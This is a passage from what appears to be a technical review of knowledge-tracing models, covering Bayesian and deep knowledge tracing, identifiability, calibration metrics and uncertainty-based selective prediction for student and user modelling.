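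Beck and Chang's parameter set with a high guessing rate breaks this rule. Its limit is also 0.11, but its initial knowledge is 0.01, so a wrong answer to the first exercise would raise the mastery probability from 0.01 to 0.10. This may not be a fault, because a complete beginner who gets an exercise wrong and reads the correction may well be more likely to know the material than before.

Shchepakin and colleagues also tested how often ordinary fitting software produces estimates that violate the constraints. They simulated 100 data sets from the same BKT parameters, each with 300 students answering ten questions. The usual algorithm came close to the true values in 80 data sets. In the other 20, its estimates were far from the true values and violated at least one constraint.

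They then took one of the data sets that had worked well and fitted it 100 times from different random starting points. Again, 80 fits were good and 20 were bad. The algorithm improves its estimate step by step and stops when no small change helps, so a poor starting point can leave it stuck on a bad estimate. A new version that kept to the constraints throughout recovered good values every time.

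This is an effective cure for a failed search, at least on simulated students who really do learn as BKT assumes. The constraints do much less about the other problems in this section:

- They don't make the average curve unambiguous. If the learning rate, the slip rate and the curve stay as in Beck and Chang's examples, every guess rate from just above 0 to about 0.48 satisfies all of them.
- They don't reliably detect semantic degeneracy. Of the three models that Doroudi and Brunskill fitted to gradual learners in 2019, two satisfy every constraint, with slip rates of 0.45 and 0.41.

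### Designed practice and ordinary records

Adding a parameter for forgetting raises the same question, because a number labelled "forgetting rate" may not measure forgetting. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, examined when it does. In their model, mastery of each topic is a matter of degree and decays at a rate specific to that topic. Practice on a topic raises mastery of it and may also raise mastery of related topics.

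With two topics, an observer can provably recover all the parameters exactly if the practice schedule includes a period of rest from both topics and a period in which the student practises each topic alone, at more than one intensity. During the rest, only forgetting can change mastery. If mastery falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in ten days, the forgetting rate is ln(0.8/0.6)/10, or about 0.029 a day. Practising one topic alone then shows how much it helps the other. The intensity must vary because, with only one intensity, an observer can't tell whether a student is responding weakly to hard practice or strongly to light practice.

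The proof assumes the observer can see mastery directly, which a tutor cannot. The recovered parameters are also sensitive to errors in the mastery values. When Kostanian and Beklaryan added errors of up to 0.01 to those values, the parameters were off by 18%. With errors of up to 0.05, they were off by a factor of more than 30.

Records of ordinary practice were a much worse basis for fitting the model. Kostanian and Beklaryan fitted it to answers from 25,000 students on 39 topics from Junyi, an online learning platform. The estimated forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty. Many researchers would take that as a sign that the estimates reflected real forgetting, since students might plausibly forget hard topics faster.

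Several checks showed otherwise. Shuffling the order of each student's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting, hardly changed the correlation. The slip rates from plain BKT, which doesn't model forgetting, had a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty. Giving all topics the same forgetting rate left the accuracy of the predictions unchanged. The last check kept the students' real practice schedule but simulated their answers, using one true forgetting rate for every topic. The fitted forgetting rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

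The cause is similar to the ambiguity in the average curve. As in BKT with forgetting, a student's mastery under steady practice settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of the learning rate to the forgetting rate. Doubling both rates leaves that level unchanged. A low success rate on a topic can therefore raise the estimated forgetting rate even if students don't forget that topic unusually fast.

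The Junyi records contained some evidence of forgetting. Adjusted for topic, accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of the answers came after a gap of a day or more, so the rest far outweighed them. The same imbalance may be one reason elapsed time did not improve BKT in Kadir's test on ASSISTments data.

Kostanian and Beklaryan also simulated 5,000 students who followed a designed schedule and gave only right or wrong answers. After they adjusted for difficulty, the estimated forgetting rates correlated at 0.40 with the true rates, compared with 0.03 when they shuffled the answers. So the design helped, but it recovered the rates only partly, and only after they had chosen parameter values that made forgetting easy to see. With their original values, the correlation was about 0.1 with or without shuffling.

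### Watching a conversation

An AI assistant that only reads what users write has less evidence than any of these tutors. It often gets only one relevant statement from a user about a given idea, whereas even a perfect BKT model needs three answers from each student to determine its parameters.

Suppose that half of all users who discuss p-values define them correctly. Here are two accounts of those users:

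- Half of them understand p-values. Of these, 80% give the right definition, and 20% of the others do too, perhaps by copying it.
- A quarter of them understand p-values. Of these, 80% give the right definition, and so do 40% of the others.

Both accounts predict that 50% of users will give the right definition, but a user who does so has an 80% chance of understanding it under the first account and only a 40% chance under the second. Records of a million users with one definition each would not distinguish the accounts, because both predict the same records. An assistant that reports 80% is relying on an assumption about how often people copy definitions, which has to come from outside those conversations.

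A longer conversation helps only if the later statements are new evidence. The proofs for BKT, like its updates, assume the same independence between answers. That assumption can fail in a conversation, because someone who has pasted a definition from a textbook can paste the next two paragraphs as well.

The user who wrote that there was "a 3% chance the null hypothesis is true" may misunderstand p-values, may have put a familiar idea carelessly, or may be repeating a line from a colleague's draft. Further fluent remarks about significance would fit all three explanations. A more useful test is to compare how the user interprets a p-value of 0.03 for two drugs, one with strong earlier evidence behind it and one that nobody expected to work. An assistant can ask about such a case rather than wait for one to come up. A user who understands p-values will not give both null hypotheses the same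 3% chance of being true.

Semantic degeneracy is a risk here too. Developers might train a system to predict users' next messages, find that one of its internal quantities rises with users' qualifications, and call that quantity expertise, although it could equally be tracking technical vocabulary or a formal style. The checks that Kostanian and Beklaryan ran suggest testing whether a count of technical terms gives the same correlation. If it does, the correlation is no evidence that the system has measured what users understand.

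## What deep knowledge tracing predicts and what it leaves unknown

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) replaces BKT's four parameters, which include its guess, slip and learning rates, with a recurrent neural network. The network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items. Piech, Bassen and colleagues reported in *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015) that it predicted answers much more accurately than BKT, but most of that advantage disappeared in later tests. The network only predicts answers and does not estimate mastery.

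### From an answer to a set of predictions

BKT runs separately for each knowledge component. DKT processes all of a student's answers as one sequence, so an answer about fractions can change the prediction for percentages. After each answer, the software goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the answer as a list of numbers. If there are M exercises, the list has 2M positions: one for a right answer to each exercise and one for a wrong answer to each. With three exercises, a right answer to the second could be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong answer to it (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). When M is large, a shorter list of random numbers stands for each combination.
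2. It combines this list, x, with the network's previous hidden state to get a new one: hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b). The hidden state is a list of 200 numbers between −1 and 1, and it is the network's only record of the student's past.
3. It converts the hidden state into M probabilities: yₜ = σ(Vhₜ + c), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each is the probability that the student would get a particular exercise right if it came next.

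The weights W, U and V and the constants b and c are the same for every student. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the student's response. If the network gave a right answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the student is right and 1.61 when the student is wrong. At each step, the loss depends only on the prediction for the exercise that the student did next, not on the other M − 1 predictions. It also doesn't measure whether the hidden state matches what the student knows.

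The main results came from a variant called long short-term memory (LSTM), which has extra mechanisms for retaining information over many steps. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) calculated in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that with 50 components, the LSTM has roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 200 for BKT.

Because of this flexibility, DKT can work without expert labels. Piech and colleagues simulated students answering 50 exercises on five concepts, without telling the network which exercise belonged to which concept, and used its predictions to sort the exercises into the right five groups. Labels still help with real students. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that on ASSISTments data from 2012, DKT's AUC was 0.718 when its inputs identified individual exercises and 0.771 when they identified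 knowledge components.

Later models replaced the recurrent network with attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. Self-attentive knowledge tracing (SAKT) keeps the student's past answers available instead of compressing them into one hidden state. To predict the next answer, it scores how similar the new question is to each past interaction and averages those interactions, giving the most similar ones the most weight. It then converts the average into a probability of a correct answer. The SAKT paper reported an AUC of 0.85 on ASSISTments 2015, but Gervet and colleagues got 0.73 on the same data, no better than DKT.

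### What remained of the accuracy claims

Piech and colleagues tested DKT on 1.4 million answers from Khan Academy, a free learning website, where its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.68 for BKT. On ASSISTments 2009, DKT's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.67 for BKT, and the best published version of BKT had reached 0.69.

Part of the gap came from the scoring. Khajah and colleagues found signs that the AUC for BKT was averaged over separate scores for each component, while the AUC for DKT pooled all the answers. Pooling produces higher scores. Suppose students get 90% of counting exercises and 40% of fraction exercises right, and a model predicts those averages for everyone. Within each component its AUC is 0.5, because it does not distinguish between students. If the two components have the same number of answers, its pooled AUC is 0.77.

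With pooled scoring, plain BKT reached an AUC of 0.73 on ASSISTments, closing about a third of the gap. Allowing for forgetting raised it to 0.83, closing about another half of the original gap. On the other three datasets, Khajah and colleagues compared DKT with a version of BKT that included forgetting, student ability and automatic grouping of exercises. The AUCs for extended BKT and DKT were 0.80 and 0.75 on simulated students, 0.75 and 0.76 on engineering statics, and 0.85 and 0.84 on Spanish exercises.

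The ASSISTments file also had a fault. When an exercise involved two skills, the file listed the student's single answer twice, so a model that processed all skills together could receive the answer in one row and then "predict" it in the next. In *Back to the basics*, Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) found that these duplicates made up about a quarter of the rows. They reproduced DKT's 0.86 with the duplicates included, but its advantage disappeared without them. Gervet and colleagues report that Xiong and colleagues, also in 2016, traced much of DKT's lead to the same duplicates. Khajah and colleagues used the original split of this file, so some of their ASSISTments figures may be too high as well.

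Wilson and colleagues went further and argued that item response theory, with the student's ability re-estimated after every answer, matched or beat DKT on all three datasets they tried. The comparison somewhat favoured item response theory, because DKT was too slow to train on individual questions in two of the datasets. There it had only broader topic labels, while the item response models could use each question's difficulty.

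Gervet and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on nine datasets. The main alternative to DKT was logistic regression, the kind of weighted formula that performance factors analysis uses. Their version added the difficulty of each question and counts of the student's earlier right and wrong answers across all components.

| Data | Logistic regression (AUC) | DKT (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.863 | 0.832 |
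| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| Pre-algebra, 2006–07 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Algebra, 2005–06 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Squirrel AI | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Engineering statics | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

DKT did worse where few students had tried each exercise, because a network with so many weights can fit chance patterns in a small sample. On data from Squirrel AI, a Chinese tutoring company, it outperformed logistic regression only after training on more than a million answers. It also did worse on the Spanish data, where a typical student gave almost 3,000 answers and the network failed to retain information from the early ones.

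DKT's largest lead, on ASSISTments 2017, depended partly on how the data recorded repeated attempts at the same question. When Gervet and colleagues kept only first attempts, the lead shrank from 0.056 to 0.016. So DKT has an advantage on large datasets and where the exact order of answers carries information, but that advantage is far smaller than the 0.17 to 0.19 over BKT reported in the original paper.

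### A predicted answer is not a measure of knowledge

Even a perfectly accurate DKT model wouldn't show whether a student has mastered a skill, which is what a tutor mainly needs to know. DKT predicts the probability of a correct response, and converting that into a probability of mastery requires guess and slip rates, which DKT doesn't have.

A student with a mastery probability of 0.95, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1 has a 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865 probability of responding correctly. Because of the slip rate, that probability could not exceed 0.9 even if the student had certainly mastered the component. If a designer applied the 0.95 mastery threshold from Corbett and Anderson's tutor to DKT's output, this student would never reach it and would be kept practising indefinitely.

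Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the same response probability can correspond to very different amounts of knowledge. Rearranging BKT's formula gives a mastery probability of (r − G)/(1 − S − G), where r is the response probability. For r = 0.80:

| Guess rate | Slip rate | Mastery probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
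| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The last row could describe a question that most people can answer from common sense, so we would learn little about the student from a prediction of 0.80 on it. The same prediction may be the highest any student gets on a badly worded question, as in the first row.

Liu and colleagues note that nobody can read a student's level of mastery directly from DKT's hidden state. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, explain the hidden state's role by splitting DKT into two parts. The first summarises past answers, and the second turns that summary into predictions, using the same form as item response theory but with many abilities instead of one. For each exercise, the network multiplies each of the 200 numbers in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results to a constant that reflects how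 easy the exercise is, and converts the total into a probability.

These 200 "abilities" have no names, however, and even their direction is arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of one hidden number and of every weight that leads into or out of it, the predictions stay the same. In one trained network, a number may therefore rise as students learn, while its counterpart falls in another network that predicts equally well. This is an identifiability problem like the ones in BKT, but with hundreds of thousands of weights.

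Researchers often build a skill estimate from the predictions themselves. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) averaged DKT's predictions over all the items a student had answered on a skill to estimate the student's knowledge of it. This can work well. According to the course notes *Module 4*, Scruggs and colleagues found in 2023 that skill estimates built from the predictions of BKT and of Elo, a rating method borrowed from chess, did better than those methods' own internal estimates. But the average depends on which exercises go into it, since a set of easy ones makes every student look more knowledgeable.

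Piech and colleagues used DKT to compare ways of ordering exercises. They simulated the students with DKT and used its average prediction as the measure of what the students had learned. Planning several exercises ahead raised DKT's predictions more than mixing topics or teaching them in blocks, but only an experiment with real students could show whether it also teaches more.

### Unstable predictions

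DKT's predictions sometimes move in the wrong direction. *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a student who got the first three steps on a component wrong and the next three right. DKT predicted a 100% chance of a right answer on the third step, which the student got wrong, and its predictions fell while the student was answering correctly. In BKT with sensible guess and slip rates, a right answer can't lower the estimate.

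In a tutor for adding and multiplying fractions, the network's predictions for some skills swung between high and low even though the student kept getting them right. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training loss was the cause. The tutor tracked 14 skills, but training scored only the prediction for the skill the student practiced next, so the network could predict almost anything for the other 13 without penalty. They changed the loss to also compare each unscored prediction with the student's next answer on that skill, however much later it came. The swings largely disappeared. The result is encouraging, but it rests on plots of one student's predictions, and even the revised network predicted progress in multiplication before the student had tried any multiplication problems.

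The largest practical test came from Khan Academy, where Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues trained an LSTM and a SAKT model on 114 million answers from 563,954 students in a sixth-grade mathematics course (*Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*, 2025). Both models had an AUC of 0.81 when tested on other students. On a smaller sample of students with long records, the LSTM had an AUC of 0.79 and SAKT 0.77, compared with 0.74 for item response theory.

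When Yamkovenko and colleagues counted any prediction above 0.5 as "right", the LSTM identified 90% of right answers but only 48% of wrong ones. Students got 71% of questions right, so in 1,000 answers the model would miss about 150 of the 290 wrong answers. Retraining on equal numbers of right and wrong answers didn't remove the difference, and neither did adding layers or question text.

Some of these errors may be impossible to predict. The model did worst on students whose mistakes were scattered singly among right answers, as slips would be (a correlation of −0.78). If a student has an 80% chance of being right, "right" is the best forecast, even though it will be wrong one time in five. These counts don't measure calibration, which is whether students given an 80% chance are in fact right about 80% of the time. Still, a teacher who relied on the forecasts to find gaps in students' knowledge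 would miss many of those gaps.

**New students.** Predictions improved quickly over a student's first 10 to 20 answers and then levelled off. Early on, a single answer had a large effect. Even after about 50 answers, switching the previous one between right and wrong typically moved the next prediction by 0.06 to 0.10. On the Squirrel AI data, however, Gervet and colleagues found that DKT came close to its best accuracy after 10 answers from a new student, while logistic regression needed 60.

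The order in which a student answers questions can change a model's predictions. Yamkovenko and colleagues invented two students who each gave seven right answers on ratios and seven wrong ones on negative numbers. One did the ratios first and the other did them last, and SAKT's final predictions for ratios differed by more than 0.10 between them. When the researchers repeated this with all pairs of 38 exercises, the average difference was 0.28. The LSTM behaved similarly.

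Real students seldom produce such clean streaks, so 0.28 probably overstates the usual effect. Recent answers help predict the next one, perhaps because a student who was distracted a minute ago is still distracted. Khajah and colleagues found that a simple average weighted toward recent answers predicted the ASSISTments data better than plain BKT. A model trained to predict the next answer can therefore improve its accuracy by lowering its predictions for every skill after a run of mistakes. Anyone who reads those predictions as a measure of knowledge will wrongly conclude that a bad ten minutes with negative numbers erased what a student knows about ratios.

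### Giving the hidden state a meaning again

One response is to keep the neural network but make it base its predictions on quantities that people can name. Cook, Zerouali and colleagues did this at the education company Amplify in *UNVaMP* (2026), using a model with three parts. The first is a recurrent network that stores information about the student's history. The second uses this information and the latest answer to estimate the student's proficiency in each skill, as an average and a variance that expresses uncertainty. The third predicts the next answer from those proficiencies alone.

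In the interpretable version, the third part is a formula from item response theory. For an exercise that needs one skill, the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(z + d)), where z is the student's proficiency in that skill and d is how easy the exercise is. If z is 1 and d is 0.5, the probability is 0.82. Only the proficiencies for an exercise's labelled skills can affect its prediction, so each proficiency is tied to a particular skill, unlike DKT's hidden numbers.

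Cook and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss for large changes between one estimate and the next, with a setting, β, that controls its strength. They compared the interpretable version with a purely neural one on four datasets. These are the AUCs without the penalty, when the models used only the basic record of answers:

| Data | BKT | Interpretable version | Neural version |
|---|---|---|---|
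| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.635 | 0.730 | 0.743 |
| EdNet (English test preparation) | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| Cloze (statistics sentences) | 0.724 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| Amplify (school mathematics) | 0.654 | 0.844 | 0.867 |

Making the state interpretable lowered the score by between 0.005 and 0.023. On the Cloze data, a form of logistic regression with many hand-designed features scored 0.846, higher than both versions of the neural model.

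Making the proficiency estimates steadier reduced accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. In versions that also used information such as the time between answers, a small penalty (β = 0.001) cut the average change in estimated proficiency on ASSISTments from 0.418 to 0.039 per step, with no loss of accuracy. On Cloze, a penalty ten times larger lowered the AUC from 0.815 to 0.733.

The Cloze data also show that an overall score can miss a useful improvement. Participants took tests two minutes, one day or three days after practising. Without information about elapsed time, the model overestimated their performance by more as the delay grew. With that information, its average error on the later tests was close to zero, although its overall AUC was slightly lower.

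UNVaMP's estimates are easier to interpret than DKT's hidden state, but they are not mastery probabilities. Proficiency is a continuous scale, and its zero point is arbitrary because adding 1 to every student's z and subtracting 1 from every d leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone has to decide how much proficiency counts as mastery. The skill names come from labels that people attached to the exercises, so if students can solve an exercise labelled "interpreting p-values" by spotting a familiar phrase, the estimate will measure how well they spot the phrase, even if it is smooth and precise.

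### Language models reading answer histories

A language model can receive the same history as text, including the wording of each question, which DKT normally lacks. Even without training on earlier students, it might then recognise that two mistakes come from the same misunderstanding. The small models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested showed little sign of this. Without such training, none of them predicted answers better than the general success rate on each question did.

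Newer and larger models may well score higher on this task, but the score would still measure only how well they predict responses. A language model can also write that a student "understands fractions but confuses ratios", which looks more like an estimate of knowledge than anything DKT produces. Checking such a diagnosis requires separate evidence, such as the student's answers to new questions on which this diagnosis and an alternative would imply different mistakes.

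## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

If an assistant skips an explanation because it estimates that a user has an 80% chance of answering correctly without one, about 80% of such users should answer correctly. Statisticians call this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. Most of the comparisons so far rely on the AUC, which doesn't measure calibration.

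### Measures of calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). For right-or-wrong outcomes, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines it by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of right answers. A bin with an average forecast of 0.75 and 65% right answers has a gap of 0.10. ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

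Two other measures score each forecast separately and then take the average:

- The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.
- Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, the same quantity that DKT minimises in training. It punishes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 0.99 followed by a wrong answer scores 4.6, while the Brier score can never exceed 1.

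Lower scores are better for both. They are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Even a forecaster who always states the true probability seldom scores zero, because answers depend partly on chance.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by predicting the average success rate for everyone. ECE also depends on the number of bins and, according to *V-ECE* (2026), tends to overestimate the true error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 forecasts of 0.8. By chance, the share of right answers will differ from 80% by 7 points on average, and ECE counts that gap as error.

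More careful binning can't fully solve this. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without assumptions about the data. They propose comparing forecasts with neighbouring values instead of sorting them into bins.

### Right overall and wrong for both groups

Suppose an assistant gives each of 200 users a 0.8 probability of correctly answering a question about p-values. Half are fluent novices, who use statistical terms easily but understand little. The other half are terse experts, whose short messages reveal little of what they know. Of the 100 novices, 65 answer correctly, as do 95 of the 100 experts.

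The 80% forecast matches the overall result of 160 right answers out of 200, so the ECE is zero. But the forecast is 15 points too high for the novices and 15 points too low for the experts. An assistant that relied on it would explain too little to many novices and too much to experts.

Here is how that forecast compares with two others for the same people:

| Forecast for novices | Forecast for experts | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
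|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.612 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.138 | 0.423 |

The forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 are far too low, but they have the same AUC as the correct ones because they rank the two groups in the same order. ECE doesn't reveal the error in giving everyone 0.80. The Brier score and log loss are both better for the correct forecasts.

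Forecasts are best tested on groups that the assistant could have told apart beforehand. No forecast can be right for every possible group, since the people who answered correctly are also a group, with a success rate of 100%. The groups must also be large enough, because with only 20 people in each, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be luck.

### Errors in real systems

DKT's estimates showed a similar pattern in 2021 on a mathematics platform in use in schools. They were well calibrated for the students in the training data, but for other students they were too high at lower ability levels and too low at higher ones. Corbett and Anderson had suspected the same of their Lisp tutor.

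Some of this is unavoidable, because a sensible forecast for a new student stays near the average until there is more evidence. But a developer who checked the forecasts only on the training students would have missed the problem.

Errors can also differ from one question to another. In *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026) tested five neural models on four datasets, using earlier answers to correct the forecasts and later answers to test them. They first applied the usual correction, which converts each forecast to log odds, multiplies it by one constant and adds another, using the same two constants for every forecast. This improved log loss but left the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and any strictly increasing formula preserves that order.

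A single formula can't help the novices and experts either. Whatever it does to 0.8, both groups will still get the same number.

Yan and colleagues then added a separate correction for each question, and made it smaller when they had fewer answers to go on. Suppose a model gives every student a 70% chance on a question that only 60% get right. After five answers, this method lowers the forecast to about 0.65, and after 50 answers to about 0.60. (A final overall adjustment may change these figures slightly.)

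The corrections raised the average AUC by between 0.019 and 0.039 on the four datasets. On data from Eedi, an online platform for school mathematics, it rose from 0.719 to 0.758. The one model that didn't benefit on Eedi already had parameters for individual questions. On ASSISTments 2017, replacing the single formula with the separate corrections improved log loss from 0.613 to 0.593 but worsened ECE from 0.012 to 0.017, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have rejected the better forecasts.

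Yan and colleagues left corrections for individual students to future work, so their results don't show whether a similar method could separate fluent novices from terse experts.

### Where better models help

A forecast near 50% may mean that the student's answer is unpredictable, or only that the model is too simple to predict it. *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a simple reference model that uses the current question and at most the five previous questions and answers.

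They measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and zero when p is 0 or 1. They then let a neural network adjust the simple model's forecasts and recorded the change in accuracy at each level of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty of the simple forecast (bits) | Change on Eedi data (points) | Change on Algebra 2005–06 (points) |
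|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | +8.9 | +2.8 |

The most uncertain band of forecasts, from about 24% to 76%, contained 75% of the Eedi forecasts and 56% of the algebra forecasts. Many answers to which the simple model gave a probability close to 50% were partly predictable.

Some of the gain reflects the weakness of the simple model. In a separate analysis of the algebra data, a similar network reduced ECE in the most uncertain band from 0.176 to 0.026, so the simple model's forecasts there were badly calibrated. But the pattern also held against a second model, based on question difficulty and student ability. In the most uncertain band, the network's accuracy was 4.2 points higher than that model's on the Eedi data and 7.9 points higher on the algebra data.

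Jiang and colleagues explain these gains by splitting average log loss into two parts. One part would remain even if the model's probabilities were correct, and the other comes from errors in those probabilities. In the example of the novices and experts, predicting 0.8 for everyone gives a log loss of 0.500. Predicting the correct probability for each group would reduce this to 0.423, so the other 0.077 comes from the model's error. With real students, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers can measure the total but not the two parts.

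### Too little evidence or noisy answers

Two users can have the same forecast for different reasons. Suppose an assistant knows nothing about Ana and gives her a 50% chance of understanding a topic. People who understand the topic answer questions about it correctly 90% of the time, and people who don't understand it are right 10% of the time. Ben has already answered 100 similar questions and got half of them right. The assistant would forecast a 50% chance that Ana answers the next question correctly, and the same for Ben.

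If Ana gets one question right, her chance of getting the next one right rises to 82%. A correct answer from Ben barely changes his chance. The uncertainty about Ana is mostly epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of evidence about her, and asking more questions reduces it. More questions don't reduce the uncertainty about Ben, which is aleatory, meaning that it comes from variation in the answers.

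The Khan Academy tests showed signs of both. Predictions improved with a student's early answers, and Yamkovenko and colleagues suggested that many of the remaining errors may have been unpredictable slips.

However, a long record doesn't guarantee relevant evidence. Jiang and colleagues found that more than 93% of the most uncertain forecasts came after a student's first 20 answers. This may be because students keep moving to new material. On Eedi, only about 6% of the last 70 questions in students' records tested a specific skill that had come up in the first 30.

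*Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that summarises a student with two lists of numbers instead of the single list used in DKT. One list represents the student's estimated level of knowledge, and the other represents how uncertain that estimate is. The model uses both lists when it compares past answers with a new question.

They also trained the model to tell a student's real answer history from an altered one, so that guesses and slips would mislead it less easily. If the latest answer was right, they changed all the earlier right answers to wrong, so that the latest looked like a lucky guess. If it was wrong, they changed all the earlier wrong answers to right, so that it looked like a slip.

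The model had the highest AUC on five of six datasets, but it beat the next best model by less than 0.01 each time. When Cheng and colleagues tested the models on data with guesses and slips, its AUC fell by 0.8%, compared with 1.1% and 1.3% for two other models. They reported only AUC and accuracy, so the results don't show whether the model made more errors when its stated uncertainty was higher.

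*KeenKT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a skewed distribution instead of a symmetric one and moves the forecast towards 0.5 as uncertainty grows. The final probability is κp + (1 − κ) × 0.5, where p is the original forecast and κ falls from 1 towards 0 with increasing uncertainty. If p is 0.9 and κ is 0.5, the result is 0.70.

Moving uncertain forecasts towards 0.5 isn't always right. Students in the Khan Academy data answered 71% of questions correctly, so 0.71 would be a better forecast for a student we know nothing about. Training may partly compensate for this, but Li and colleagues also reported only AUC and accuracy, so the calibration of the final forecasts remains untested.

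### Repeated dropout and selective prediction

Developers can also estimate uncertainty without building a new model. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a neural network at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) left it on and ran each prediction 100 times, with different parts switched off each time. If the 100 forecasts vary widely, the prediction depends heavily on which parts of the network are active.

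The average forecast doesn't show whether the runs disagree. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as when every run gives 0.5, and the entropy of that average is 1 bit in both cases. To distinguish the cases, Mitton and colleagues subtract the average entropy of the individual runs from the entropy of the average. The individual runs average 0.47 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, which leaves 0.53 bits and zero. This difference measures how much the runs disagree and is used as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

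They warn that the two kinds of uncertainty can't always be fully separated, and some of their results support this. Uncertainty from a lack of evidence should shrink as a student answers more questions. The spread of forecasts shrank for two attention-based models, but for DKT it grew over the first 20 questions. The spread also depends on how much of the network the developer switches off, so it is better for ranking predictions by uncertainty than for stating a margin of error.

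Mitton and colleagues used it for selective prediction, in which a system withholds its least certain forecasts and passes those cases to a person. They tested DKT, SAKT and a newer attention-based model on about 149,000 answers from 1,493 Eedi students who were not in the training data. Withholding the 20% of predictions with the widest spread had these effects:

- Accuracy on the remaining predictions was 2.3 to 3.0 points higher, up from about 72%.
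- The AUC rose by 0.019 to 0.024.
- The error rate among the withheld predictions was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate among the others.

The benefit is modest. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 278 would be wrong. If the 200 predictions withheld and sent to a teacher have 1.5 times the error rate of the others, they include about 76 of those errors, compared with about 56 in a random 200. The teacher would also review about 124 correct predictions, and about 202 errors would go unreviewed.

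For comparison, Mitton and colleagues withheld the forecasts that were most ambiguous according to item response theory, and the AUC rose by less than 0.005. This method was at a disadvantage because it estimated each student's ability from only the first 30 answers, while the networks kept using new ones. They did not test recalibrating the network's ordinary forecasts or comparing several separately trained networks, which are both strong alternatives.

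Confident errors are a bigger problem for this approach, because the system never withholds them. Mitton and colleagues divided students into four groups by ability and found that the weakest group had the fewest predictions withheld, 16% to 17%. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't simply refer struggling students to teachers. But they also found that the networks often predicted failure on hard questions with high confidence, and they call for more work on calibration before anyone relies on such forecasts. Some weak students may therefore have few predictions withheld because the network overestimates their chance of failing.

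Eedi's *Knowing When to Defer*, an article for general readers about the same research, suggests sending uncertain cases to a teacher or giving the student another diagnostic question. Neither approach has had a classroom trial, so researchers have measured the benefit to predictions but not yet to learning.

### Later answers and actual knowledge

All these tests compare forecasts with later answers. Because people can guess, even a perfectly calibrated forecast of their answers can leave it unclear what they know. If 65% of the fluent novices get a true-or-false question right, as forecast, perhaps only 30% knew the answer and the other 35% guessed correctly.

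A separate test after the lessons would help check a model's skill estimates, especially if it used unfamiliar problems that students can't solve by recognising a phrase. According to the course notes *Module 4*, researchers rarely, if ever, compare deep models' estimates with such tests, because most large datasets don't include them. Even a good test measures skill only indirectly, through students' answers, though fewer of those answers result from guessing or memorised phrases.

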